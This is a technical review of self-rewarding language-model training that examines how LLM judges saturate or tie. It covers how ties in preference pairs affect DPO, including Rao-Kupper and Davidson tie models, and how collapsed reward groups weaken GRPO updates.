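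### When the answers themselves converge

Even a fixed judge can give closer scores over time if the chosen and rejected answers become more alike. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (August 2025) ran the ordinary self-rewarding loop for four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini, which took no part in the training, scored the pairs from each round. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

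The score gap could have shrunk because the answers were converging, or because both were nearing the highest score GPT-4o-mini would give on the same five-point rubric. The growing similarity of the representations is better evidence of convergence because it doesn't depend on a score.

The researchers explain why this would weaken training by looking at the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines the direction and size of each update. For one pair, with $\Delta = \hat{r}(y_w) - \hat{r}(y_l)$, it is

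$$-\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

The factor $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$ starts each round at one half. The last bracket is the change that would make the chosen answer more probable minus the change that would do the same for the rejected one. If the answers are close paraphrases, the two changes almost cancel. The size of this bracket is provably at most $C\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the internal representations of the two answers.

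The proof idealises each text as a point in a continuous space. $C$ also depends on the pair and on the model, so the update is sure to vanish only if $C$ doesn't grow as the answers converge. The argument concerns similar texts, and texts with equal scores needn't be similar. For example, two carpet answers can deserve the same score but recommend different cleaners, in which case the update between them can be large.

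The proposed remedy takes the rejected and chosen answers from different stages of training. For each prompt, the current model and the initial model write seven answers each, and the current model scores all fourteen. The rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of the fourteen, or the current model's if the two models tie for lowest. The chosen answer is at first the current model's highest-scoring one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of them scores higher than the chosen answer, it replaces it. The current model then trains on the revised pairs.

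Each round of this method trains two models, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four rounds of the ordinary loop. They also tested a version that used the initial model's rejected answers but no future model. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B after the last round, with GPT-4o as the benchmark judge.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
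| Ordinary loop, four rounds | 19.9% | 8.8% |
| Old rejected answers only, four rounds | 25.7% | 13.4% |
| Old rejected and future chosen answers, two rounds | 27.9% | 14.6% |

Most of the gain came from the old rejected answers. The future model's contribution may have been small because scores are capped at 5. Its best answer replaces the current one only if it scores strictly higher, so once the current model regularly gives its own best answer a 5, few answers can be replaced. The initial model's weaker answers can still score below 5, which preserves a gap between the chosen and rejected answers.

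The method also beat the ordinary loop with Qwen 2.5 7B (34.0% against 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length) and, by a smaller margin, with Llama 3.1 70B (38.7% against 35.6%). With Mistral 7B, it did better on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard but slightly worse on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. The researchers warn that the method depends on the ordinary loop producing some improvement, and they didn't combine it with a meta-judge.

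In the ordinary loop, replacing the self-judge with Auto-J 13B, a separate model built for judging that stayed fixed throughout, raised the final Arena-Hard score from 8.8% to 13.8% and the uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 19.7% to 28.9%. The AlpacaEval 2 gain disappeared after correction for length (19.6% against 19.9%), so the fixed judge may mainly have led the model to write longer answers.

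### Two opinions inside one model

A model trained with DPO has two sources of preferences, the scores it writes as a judge and the implicit reward $\hat{r}$ from the DPO loss. If self-rewarding training works well, the two should usually favour the same answer. Zhou and colleagues checked this with Mistral 7B and found that the two disagreed on 48 to 52% of pairs in all three rounds, about as often as they would by chance.

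The disagreement was nearly as high, at 48 to 50%, on pairs the model had just trained on. The implicit reward usually matches the previous round's labels on such pairs, so the new judge probably contradicted about half of the old judge's labels. An improved judge should overturn some labels, but a rate this close to chance suggests that many of the old labels carried little information.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the five-point score with pairwise comparison, averaging the judge's probabilities over two prompt wordings and both answer orders. They trained the judge and the implicit reward to agree, and used a pair for DPO only when both picked the same answer. They report a 14% improvement in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Agreement is only a partial safeguard, because the judge and the implicit reward come from the same parameters and can make the same mistake.

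Other variants change what the model scores. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge single steps of a mathematical solution, on the grounds that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a loop whose reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer. This reward is continuous and has no five-point ceiling, so the guarantees don't apply to a loop that trains on scores from a judge.

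### A changing judge and a frozen one

None of these experiments directly shows how much harm comes from the judge changing during training. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing the ordinary loop with one with a frozen judge. Its main experiments used safety prompts and treated each verdict as right or wrong, with GPT-5 as the reference for both the answers and the judge's verdicts.

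Under normal conditions, three of the four models improved over three rounds. For example, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that GPT-5 judged good rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. For the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. This model's answers were about as good as the others' at the start, but its verdicts matched GPT-5's only 71.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

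To test whether weak judging could cause such a collapse, the researchers flipped some of Llama 3.1 8B's correct verdicts. Three rounds of training improved the model's answers by only 0.3 points when initial agreement was lowered to 80.6%, and made them 13.3 points worse when it was lowered to 72.1%. When the researchers corrected wrong verdicts instead, the share of good answers reached 95.6%.

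The ordinary loop and the loop with the frozen judge shared the same first update on the corrupted labels, so any difference between them arose later. At 72.1% initial agreement, the ordinary loop lost another 12.8 points by the third round, while the loop with the frozen judge lost 0.1. At 17% agreement, the ordinary loop lost another 48.8 points and the loop with the frozen judge lost 6.0. Most of the later damage therefore came from the judge getting worse as the model trained on its own bad labels.

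This experiment shows how a fault in the judge can grow when the judge trains on its own output, as the meta-judge's bias toward high scores appears to have grown. It doesn't measure the effect of saturation, because flipped verdicts are different from ties.

Freezing the judge prevents its judging from improving, so Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise. At the start of each round, they work out which changes to the model's parameters would alter its verdicts on 16 sample answers. They then halve the part of each update that would make those changes. The three models that were already improving finished within 0.3 points of their results under ordinary training. Llama 3.2 3B finished at 84.4% instead of 45.4%, but that was still below the 88.6% it scored before any self-rewarding training.

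## What do ties do to preference pairs?

When two answers get the same score, a developer who needs preference labels can drop the pair, pick a winner at random, ask the judge again and average the scores, or train on the pair as a tie.

Llama 3 70B, for example, scored answers from 1 to 5 and gave both answers the same score on 42.5% of pairs. It scored the better answer higher on 50.1% and the worse answer higher on 7.4%. "Better" here means preferred by GPT-4, and some of the ties may be right.

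### Dropping ties or tossing a coin

| Treatment | Labels | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the ties | 575 | 501 | 74 | 87% |
| Break them at random | 1,000 | about 713 | about 287 | 71% |

The extra 425 labels in the second dataset come from coin tosses, so they are right and wrong equally often. They add noise but no information about which answer is better, and correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about 427 in both datasets.

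Dropping ties causes a different problem. A judge ties most often on answers that are close in quality, so the 575 remaining pairs are mostly easy ones. Three of the six carpet pairs remain, and each compares P, which recommends hot water, with a sound answer. A model can learn from them not to recommend hot water, but it can't learn that R's advice about a hidden patch makes R better than Q. If the scores have saturated, most of the dropped pairs contain two good answers, so the model learns more about avoiding bad answers than about improving good ones.

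Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, call discarding tied pairs wasteful but note that it is common. Meta's developers discarded pairs of similar answers when they trained Llama 3 with DPO. The developers of Qwen2 had a reward model score several answers per prompt and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

### What DPO learns from each dataset

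Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the implicit rewards of two answers, and let $\gamma$ be the share of labels that favour the first. The DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = \gamma$, which gives

$$\Delta = \log \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the model can't tell the tied pairs from the others, it fits one average to all of them. Dropping the ties gives a $\gamma$ of 0.87 and a learned difference $\Delta$ of 1.91. Breaking the ties at random gives a $\gamma$ of 0.71 and a $\Delta$ of 0.91, about half as large. If the model can recognise the tied pairs, it can learn a large difference for the clear pairs and a difference near zero for the ties.

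Training without close pairs does not teach a model to give them a small difference. Chen and colleagues measured this with a translation model. After DPO on clear pairs only, its $\Delta$ on new pairs of nearly equal translations had a mean of 0.7 but a standard deviation of 13.2, so it gave most of these pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. When the training data also contained close pairs, the standard deviation fell to 4.8.

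Randomly broken ties can therefore teach something useful, namely that whatever distinguishes the two answers doesn't matter. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use ties on purpose for this. In ordinary preference data, better answers may also be longer, so DPO can learn to reward length. Suppose we add pairs made of an answer and a padded copy of it, and let a coin pick the winner. The average loss on such a pair is

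$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is lowest at $\Delta = 0$. The push towards zero is proportional to $\tanh(\Delta/2)$. It is nil if the model is already indifferent, 0.46 of its maximum at $\Delta = 1$ and 0.96 at $\Delta = 4$.

Training on a tie does not change a model that already has no preference between the two responses, so Moya and colleagues select the ties on which an ordinary DPO model most strongly prefers one response. They report that training on these ties reduces the model's reliance on irrelevant features about as much as training on a larger random selection does. Their theory covers a simplified model and small amounts of added data, but they also tried the method on language models.

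The tied answers in that work are nearly equal in quality because the researchers change the preferred answer while leaving its substance almost untouched. Answers that a saturated judge scores as ties may differ more in quality. If R's extra precaution is the main difference between Q and R, training on labels assigned by coin toss teaches the model that the precaution has no value.

The coin toss also has to be fair. If the pipeline always picks the shorter of two tied answers, all 425 labels favor the shorter answer, and DPO trains the model to write shorter answers. A developer can avoid the randomness of single tosses by including each tied pair twice at half weight, once with each answer as the winner. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022) describes the same convention in rankings of algorithms, where a tie often counts as half a win for each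 side.

### Asking again and averaging

Averaging repeated judgements can separate tied answers if the judge's scores vary. In the earlier example, the judge's probabilities for a 5, a 4 and a 3 were 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 for answer Q, and 0.90, 0.10 and 0 for answer R. If each request draws a new score from these probabilities, the averages compare as follows.

| Judgements per answer | R ahead | Tie | Q ahead |
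|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5% | 57.5% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 67.4% | 25.7% | 6.9% |
| 11 | 94.2% | 3.9% | 1.9% |

As the number of judgements grows, the averages approach the expected scores, 4.55 for Q and 4.9 for R. A developer with access to the judge's probabilities can compute these expected scores without repeated requests. With $N$ judgements per answer, the gap between the averages has a standard error of about $0.66/\sqrt{N}$. This is nearly twice the true gap of 0.35 when each answer is judged once, and it falls to about 0.20 with eleven judgements per answer.

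Averaging repeated scores breaks ties only if the scores vary. If the judge always gives both answers a 5, both averages stay at 5 however many times it scores them. If nearly all the scores are at the maximum, averaging can still separate the answers, but it takes many scores. For example, if the judge gives Q a 5 on 99% of requests and R a 5 on 99.9%, and a 4 otherwise, their averages over eleven scores each still tie about 89% of the time.

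Averaging also breaks ties that should remain. Suppose two answers are equally good and both have Q's probabilities. Single scores tie on 49% of requests, averages of three on 28% and averages of eleven on about 14%. The remaining pairs get a winner by chance, so for equal answers averaging uses extra compute to produce more random labels.

A developer could require a minimum score gap, such as twice the gap's standard error. For Q and R with eleven judgements each, that threshold is 0.40 points, above the expected gap of 0.35. The rule would reject most pairs in which one response won by chance, but it would also reject Q and R more often than not.

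Repetition doesn't remove errors that the judge makes every time, either, as with Sunkavalli's essay judges.

### Picking the highest and the lowest

Self-rewarding pipelines pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and these two rarely tie, even when the answers are equally good. If four equally good answers all have Q's probabilities, all four tie on 14% of prompts when each is scored once, but on only 3% when each score is an average of three, as Yuan and colleagues used.

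The highest and lowest of these four averages differ by 0.67 points on average, even though the answers are equal in quality. The rule picks the answers with the luckiest and unluckiest draws, so a gap appears whenever the scores contain noise. Sampling more answers widens the gap, because unusually high and low averages become more likely.

When quality does vary, part of the gap is real. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the answers' true scores (the averages they would get from endless judgements) and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation of the noise in each measured average. If both follow normal distributions, the real share of the gap is, on average,

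$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

With three judgements per answer, $\sigma_e$ is about 0.34 in this example. If $\tau$ is 0.5, 68% of the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores is real, compared with only 8% if $\tau$ is 0.1. DPO still initially gives both kinds of pair the same weight. This matters most in later rounds of self-training, when the sampled answers may have become more similar.

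### Two models with room for a tie

The fourth option is to record the tie as a separate outcome, using one of two old extensions of the Bradley-Terry model. Let answer $i$ have reward $r_i$ and strength $\lambda_i = e^{r_i}$.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967) reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences and calls a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. Their model is

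$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \nu \lambda_j}, \qquad P(i \sim j) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\,\lambda_i \lambda_j}{(\lambda_i + \nu\lambda_j)(\lambda_j + \nu\lambda_i)}.$$

Here $i \succ j$ means that $i$ wins, $i \sim j$ means a tie, and $\nu \ge 1$ controls how common ties are. The probability that $i$ wins is $\sigma(r_i - r_j - \alpha)$, which is the Bradley-Terry curve shifted by the threshold $\alpha = \log \nu$. When $\nu = 1$, the threshold is zero and ties have zero probability.

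Roger Davidson (1970) instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + 2\nu_D\,g + \lambda_j}, \qquad P(i \sim j) = \frac{2\nu_D\,g}{\lambda_i + 2\nu_D\,g + \lambda_j}.$$

Here $g = \sqrt{\lambda_i \lambda_j}$ is the geometric mean of the two strengths. $\nu_D \ge 0$ controls how common ties are, and there are no ties when $\nu_D = 0$. Chen and colleagues chose $\nu = 3$ and $\nu_D = 1$, which make two equally good answers tie half the time in either model.

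Suppose R's reward is 1 higher than Q's. Then $\lambda_R$ is 2.718 times $\lambda_Q$, and the three models give these probabilities.

| Model | R wins | Tie | Q wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73.1% | none | 26.9% |
| Rao-Kupper, $\nu = 3$ | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| Davidson, $\nu_D = 1$ | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |

Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, list attractive properties of Davidson's version. One is that the outcomes other than ties follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In the table, leaving out ties gives 38.7 out of 53.0, or 73.1%, while the same calculation for the Rao-Kupper model gives 81%. Another is that a tie counts as half a win for each side when we estimate the strengths. If every item meets every other equally often, the estimated order is the same as in a league that awards two points for a win and one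 for a tie.

With $\nu_D = 1$, Davidson's formula gives R a win probability of $\sigma(\Delta/2)^2$, which is the chance of winning two independent Bradley-Terry comparisons, each with half the reward difference. A tie then corresponds to one win and one loss, much like the ties that result when a judge picks a different response after the order is swapped.

We can fit both models to the 501, 425 and 74 verdicts by treating them as one comparison repeated 1,000 times. Davidson's model gives a reward difference of 1.91, the same as we get by dropping the ties, with $\nu_D = 1.10$. The Rao-Kupper model gives 1.27, with $\nu = 3.5$. These are only rough averages, because the pairs don't all have the same difference in quality. Still, the estimated size of a preference depends on the tie model, even when the verdicts are the same.

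### Training DPO on ties

Chen and colleagues replace Bradley-Terry in DPO with each model in turn, using the implicit reward difference $\Delta$ in place of $r_i - r_j$. They call the two versions DPO-RK and DPO-D. The loss is the negative logarithm of the win probability for a pair labelled as a win, and of the tie probability for a pair labelled as a tie. Training increases $\Delta$ on a win and moves it towards zero on a tie.

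Training with the new losses also continues to separate clear pairs for longer than with ordinary DPO. At $\Delta = 2$, ordinary DPO's update has a weight of only 0.12, because the Bradley-Terry model already gives the chosen answer an 88% chance of winning. The weight is 0.29 in DPO-RK and 0.27 in DPO-D, because both models still leave a fair chance of a tie at that difference.

The researchers tested this on two translation tasks and one summarisation task. For translation, BLOOMZ-mt-7b, an open multilingual model, wrote 32 translations of each source sentence, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored them against a human translation. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 for French to English.

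For summarisation, they used Pythia 2.8B and TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. TL;DR had no marked ties, so they first trained a DPO model on all of it, then used the pair with the smallest $\Delta$ for each prompt as ties, about 14,000 pairs in total.

The table compares DPO on clear pairs, DPO on clear and tied pairs (with one answer in each tie still labelled the winner), and the two new versions on the same combined data. The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. For translation, the table gives the best BLEURT score and the smallest distance at which the method reached it. For summaries, it gives the win rate against human-written summaries at $\beta = 0.3$, judged by the reward model PairRM.

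| Training | Chinese to English, BLEURT | Distance | Summaries, win rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs | 67.1 | 29.0 | 63.7% | 10.0 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 | 58.6% | 4.5 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 | 68.8% | 22.5 |

The first row leaves out one run that scored 67.7 on BLEURT by producing repetitive translations three times as long as the human ones.

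Ties made ordinary DPO slightly worse at both tasks and kept it closer to the reference model. The theory predicts this, since $\Delta = 0$ on a tie means the model should keep the reference model's relative probabilities for the two answers. DPO-RK and DPO-D avoided the loss in quality. In Chinese to English translation, they matched the best score of DPO trained on clear pairs while staying less than half as far from the reference model. This is useful because runs that moved very far from it tended to exploit the metric.

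The win rates come from 256 summaries, so each has a margin of error of about six points, and every experiment used a single random seed. At other values of $\beta$, DPO on clear pairs reached 71.5%, the same as the best DPO-D run, so the new versions didn't raise the highest win rate. The benefit was even smaller in French-to-English translation, where all four methods reached BLEURT scores between 76.4 and 76.6. Translations from DPO-RK's best run were also 20% longer than the human ones and scored 31.4 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, compared with more than 38 for DPO on clear pairs.

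The clearest gain was in recognising ties. On new Chinese-to-English pairs, half of them tied, a Rao-Kupper classifier using the model's implicit rewards identified 72% of the ties after DPO-RK training, compared with 33% after DPO training on clear pairs. Its accuracy on clear pairs was lower with DPO-RK, at 75% compared with 87%.

To check that the summary ties were real, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels on all of them and reran ordinary DPO. The win rate was 60.9% with the swapped labels and 58.6% with the originals, a difference well within the margin of error, so the original labels on those pairs carried little usable information. A saturated LLM judge may also tie answers that differ in quality. If it gives a clearly better answer the same 5 as a worse one, DPO-RK and DPO-D will train the model to treat them as equal. Neither study shows how the tie models perform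 on such labels, because Chen and colleagues didn't use an LLM judge's tied scores and Moya and colleagues' later work keeps the ordinary DPO loss.

### What a forced choice hides

We can keep ties only if the judge can report them, but many pairwise prompts and annotation guidelines require a winner. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that we can't learn from such forced choices how often two answers are truly equal, no matter how many we collect.

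Let $q$ be the share of forced choices that favour answer A over answer B. Pick any tie share $u$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and set

$$\pi_A = (1-u)\,q, \qquad \pi_T = u, \qquad \pi_B = (1-u)(1-q),$$

where $\pi_A$, $\pi_T$ and $\pi_B$ are the true probabilities of A winning, a tie and B winning. If the forced choice leaves out the tie and preserves the ratio of the other two, the share that favours A is

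$$\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B} = \frac{(1-u)\,q}{(1-u)\,q + (1-u)(1-q)} = q.$$

The tie share $u$ cancels out, so it can't be recovered from the preference labels. For example, if 60% of a judge's labels favor A, there may be no ties at all. But the judge's true verdicts could also be 30% for A, 50% ties and 20% for B, or 6%, 90% and 4%. DPO would learn the same reward difference, 0.41, in all three cases, even though the answers are almost always equal in the last one. Collecting more labels gives a more precise value of $q$, the share that favor A, but leaves $u$ unknown.

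A judge might instead break ties at random. If it picks A in a share $a$ of the ties, then $q = \pi_A + a\,\pi_T$. This limits the possible tie share but still doesn't determine it. After random tie-breaking, the Llama 3 70B example has 71% correct and 29% wrong labels. With 50/50 tie-breaking, any tie share from 0 to 57% could have produced those figures. The actual share was 42.5%, which can't be worked out from the finished labels.

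Zhang and colleagues also simulated 1,000 comparisons, about a fifth of them ties, with two human raters and two LLM judges. When the raters and judges could report ties, the estimated tie probability converged on the true one. When the researchers replaced every tie with a random winner, the estimate was still about 10 percentage points too low at the end of the simulation. The simulated verdicts came from the same kind of model that the method fits, so the result illustrates the proof but is only weak evidence about real judges.

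A tie option solves only part of the problem, because it shows how often a judge calls two answers equal, and the judge can be wrong about that. Without a tie option, those judgments can't be recovered from the labels. Chen and colleagues point out that guidelines for human annotators typically exclude ties, so finding out how many pairs in those datasets are truly equal would require comparing them again.

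## What does a saturated score do as a reward?

In GRPO, the judge's score is itself the reward, so a developer never has to decide what to do with a tied pair. As before, answer $i$ in a group of $G$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon},$$

with the group's mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $s$, plus a tiny constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero. Leaving aside some limits on the size of each step, the prompt then changes the model's parameters in proportion to

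$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

If all four carpet answers score 5, every advantage is 0 and so is the whole sum, so the model learns nothing from the group, just as if all four had scored 1. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* that this failure doesn't show up in the usual training curves, because loss and accuracy look stable while the updates stop having any effect.

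### One 4 among seven 5s

A nearly saturated group causes a different problem. Suppose seven answers score 5 and the eighth scores 4. The mean is 4.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the advantages are

$$\frac{5 - 4.875}{0.331} \approx +0.38 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4 - 4.875}{0.331} \approx -2.65.$$

The seven answers that scored 5 all get the same small positive advantage, so the model learns nothing about which of them is best. It mainly learns to avoid the eighth answer, whose advantage is negative and seven times as large in magnitude.

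As with the four carpet answers, the size of the gap makes no difference. If one answer in a group of $G$ scores lower than the rest, its advantage is always $-\sqrt{G-1}$ and the others get $1/\sqrt{G-1}$, whether the low score is a 4 or a 1. In a group of 64, the low-scoring answer gets −7.9. He and colleagues show that the squared advantages in a group add up to $G s^2/(s+\epsilon)^2$, which is almost exactly $G$ if the scores differ noticeably and 0 if they are all equal. A group with one stray 4 therefore gets as much total weight as a group whose scores cover the whole scale.

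The stray 4 may be an accident. Suppose all eight answers are equally good, and the judge gives each a 5 with 97% probability and a 4 otherwise. All eight then score 5 in 78% of groups, exactly one scores 4 in 19%, and two or more score 4 in 2%. Only groups with mixed scores change the model, and about nine in ten of those penalise a single answer at random.

Random penalties tend to cancel over many prompts, though they make training noisier. But if the 4s follow a pattern, their effects add up. For example, if the judge takes off a point slightly more often when an answer has no bullet points, the model learns to use bullet points, and saturated groups provide little other signal to outweigh this.

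### Dividing by a small spread

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to dividing by the standard deviation. They treat each reward as true quality plus noise. In the earlier example of three averaged scores, noise accounts for 32% of the variance in a group whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 92% in a group where it is 0.1. The division gives every group's rewards a variance of 1, so both groups get the same weight. Without it, their rewards would have standard deviations of about 0.60 and 0.35, so the noisier group would count for less, although most of the variation in its rewards would still be noise.

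Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B with scores from a separate reward model. Leaving out the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6%. It also raised the win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%, each with a margin of error of about four points. The division made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics, which fits the explanation because those rewards contain almost no noise.

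In image generation, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found that reward models often gave nearly identical scores to similar images. As training continued, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark or oversaturated, depending on the reward model. They attribute this to the factor of $1/s$ in the update, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores within a group of images. The reward differences shrink along with $s$, so the updates don't grow as the scores cluster, but they become too large relative to the real differences in quality. They instead use each image's share of wins in pairwise comparisons as the reward.

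### More equal rewards as the model improves

Most measurements of collapsed groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, come from tasks where a program marks each answer right or wrong. With only two possible rewards, ties are common. He et al. trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and report collapse rates of 28 to 45%.

Across 245 training runs, the collapse rate early in training explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. But the runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which could affect both collapse and accuracy, so we can't infer from this correlation how much accuracy a model loses because of collapse.

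Collapse can become more common as a model improves. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% while Qwen2.5-7B trained on right-or-wrong rewards. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports that, after training, groups with little spread were concentrated at average rewards close to 1. There may be little left to learn from a prompt when a program correctly marks every answer right, but a judge that gives every answer a 5 may have missed differences between them.

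### A judge that gave the maximum 573 times in 600

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, measured saturation in a judge whose scores formed part of a GRPO reward. Their training method, TraceLift, divides a programming task between two models. A planner writes the reasoning, then a frozen executor reads it and writes the program. The planner's reward is

$$R = 0.5\,X + 0.5\,m\,u.$$

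Here $X$ is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and $m$ is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning. The uplift $u$ is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, estimated from three attempts each way. A reward model trained for this purpose normally supplies $m$. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct supplied it instead, as an ordinary prompted judge with the same rubric.

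The judge gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged samples, or 95.5%. The mean score was 0.990, so the other 27 samples averaged about 0.78. If the scores were independent and each group had eight samples, 69% of groups would contain only maximum scores and another 26% would contain exactly one lower score.

Han and colleagues prove that a constant judge score adds no ranking. Let $q_i$ be the executor's chance of success with reasoning $i$, and $q_0$ its chance without any. If the judge gives every sample in a group the same score $c$, the expected reward is

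$$0.5\,q_i + 0.5\,c\,(q_i - q_0) = 0.5\,(1+c)\,q_i - 0.5\,c\,q_0.$$

Only $q_i$ differs between samples, so this reward ranks them as the tests alone would. GRPO cancels the last term when it subtracts the mean, and the factor $0.5(1+c)$ when it divides by the standard deviation. The planner could still learn because the reward also included test results. With a constant judge score as the whole reward, the planner would have learned nothing.

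The table gives the share of programming problems solved after training Qwen2.5-7B with each reward.

| Benchmark | Tests only | Tests, uplift and judge | Tests, uplift and trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 70.12% | 67.07% | 72.56% |
| HumanEval+ | 61.59% | 62.20% | 64.02% |
| MBPP | 59.00% | 58.80% | 61.20% |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.75% | 31.75% | 36.00% |
| All problems | 52.28% | 51.54% | 54.89% |

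The version with the judge did about as well as tests alone, as we would expect from the proof for a nearly constant score. The difference of 0.7 points is about nine problems out of 1,200. The trained scorer beat the judge by a larger margin, 3.35 points, and did better on all four benchmarks, but the comparison covers only one planner model and one judge.

To train the scorer, Han and colleagues collected 6,000 problems, each with one good piece of reasoning and several copies with a deliberate flaw, such as a missing edge case. On new mathematics problems, the scorer ranked the good reasoning above a flawed copy in 99.2% of pairs. The average score was 0.93 for good reasoning and 0.27 for flawed copies. The planner's own attempts are probably harder to tell apart, because they don't differ by a planted error.

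Prompted judges don't always saturate on this kind of material. The LLM judge that scored the scorer's training data gave the flawed mathematics reasoning low average scores, between 0.23 and 0.37 depending on the type of flaw. However, that judge could see the correct final answer, which made the flaws easier to spot.

### When every answer meets the rubric

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, studied collapse when a judge supplies the whole reward. In their method, RACE, one Qwen3-8B model alternates between answering prompts and writing a rubric for each one. A frozen Qwen3-1.7B judge uses the rubric to score eight answers.

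EvoLM alternates between training answer generation and rubric generation, in phases of fixed length. On 100 fixed prompts, all eight answers in a group received the same reward in 27 to 32% of groups at each check through step 800, and in 44% at step 1,000.

RACE excludes a group from the update if its rewards have too little spread or too many ties, with an initial limit of 70% tied pairs. A group with seven scores of 5 and one of 4 has 21 ties among its 28 pairs, or 75%, so RACE would exclude it. A rule that excluded only groups with zero spread would keep it.

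If the answers in an excluded group are also very similar in wording and meaning, RACE ignores the group. Otherwise it attributes the saturation to the rubric and stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Once saturated groups become common enough, RACE trains the model to write rubrics for these stored pairs. A rubric earns a higher reward if it widens the score gap while keeping the same answer ahead. When the rubric rewards stop improving, RACE goes back to training the model on answering prompts.

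The original direction may be wrong, because it comes from the old rubric's scores. If all eight answers tied, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which one counts as better, and the model then learns to write rubrics that favour an arbitrary answer. Near ties were 5.2% of cases in the researchers' diagnostics, so most rubric updates were based on at least some difference in score.

While RACE trained the answers, 24.5% of 32,653 groups had eight equal rewards. In 95.5% of these collapsed groups, every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1 (the match with TraceLift's 95.5% is a coincidence), and in 2.2% every answer scored 0.2 or less. Chen and colleagues conclude that groups almost always collapse because every answer meets all the criteria. But the judge gives one overall score instead of marking each criterion separately, so leniency could produce the same pattern.

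Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 75.4% of all groups, including many that didn't collapse. These figures imply that about 31% of the high-scoring groups collapsed, compared with 4 to 5% of the others.

Adapting the rubric seems to have kept the collapse rate from rising, since the rate was 24.2% around step 50 and 22.4% around step 700. Scores within a group still moved closer together, with their average standard deviation falling from 0.073 to 0.064. RACE's collapse rate is lower than EvoLM's, but this comparison is only suggestive because RACE's figures come from its training prompts and EvoLM's come from 100 fixed prompts.

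Each of the rubric generator's groups contains eight candidate rubrics for the same stored pair of answers, and all eight earned the same reward in only 4.56% of groups. This collapse rate reflects how much the rubrics' rewards differ, so it can't be compared with the 24.5% for answers.

After 500 updates on answers, the RACE model averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM.

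### What the remedies cost

Dropping groups adds little computation, because GRPO already computes the spread of the rewards. But dropping a group with no spread changes little, since its advantages are already zero. A version of RACE that used only a filter for collapsed groups averaged 70.9%, no better than EvoLM. Also excluding groups with a little spread may matter more. When Chen and colleagues put all the excluded groups back into the updates, RACE's average fell from 73.0% to 70.8%.

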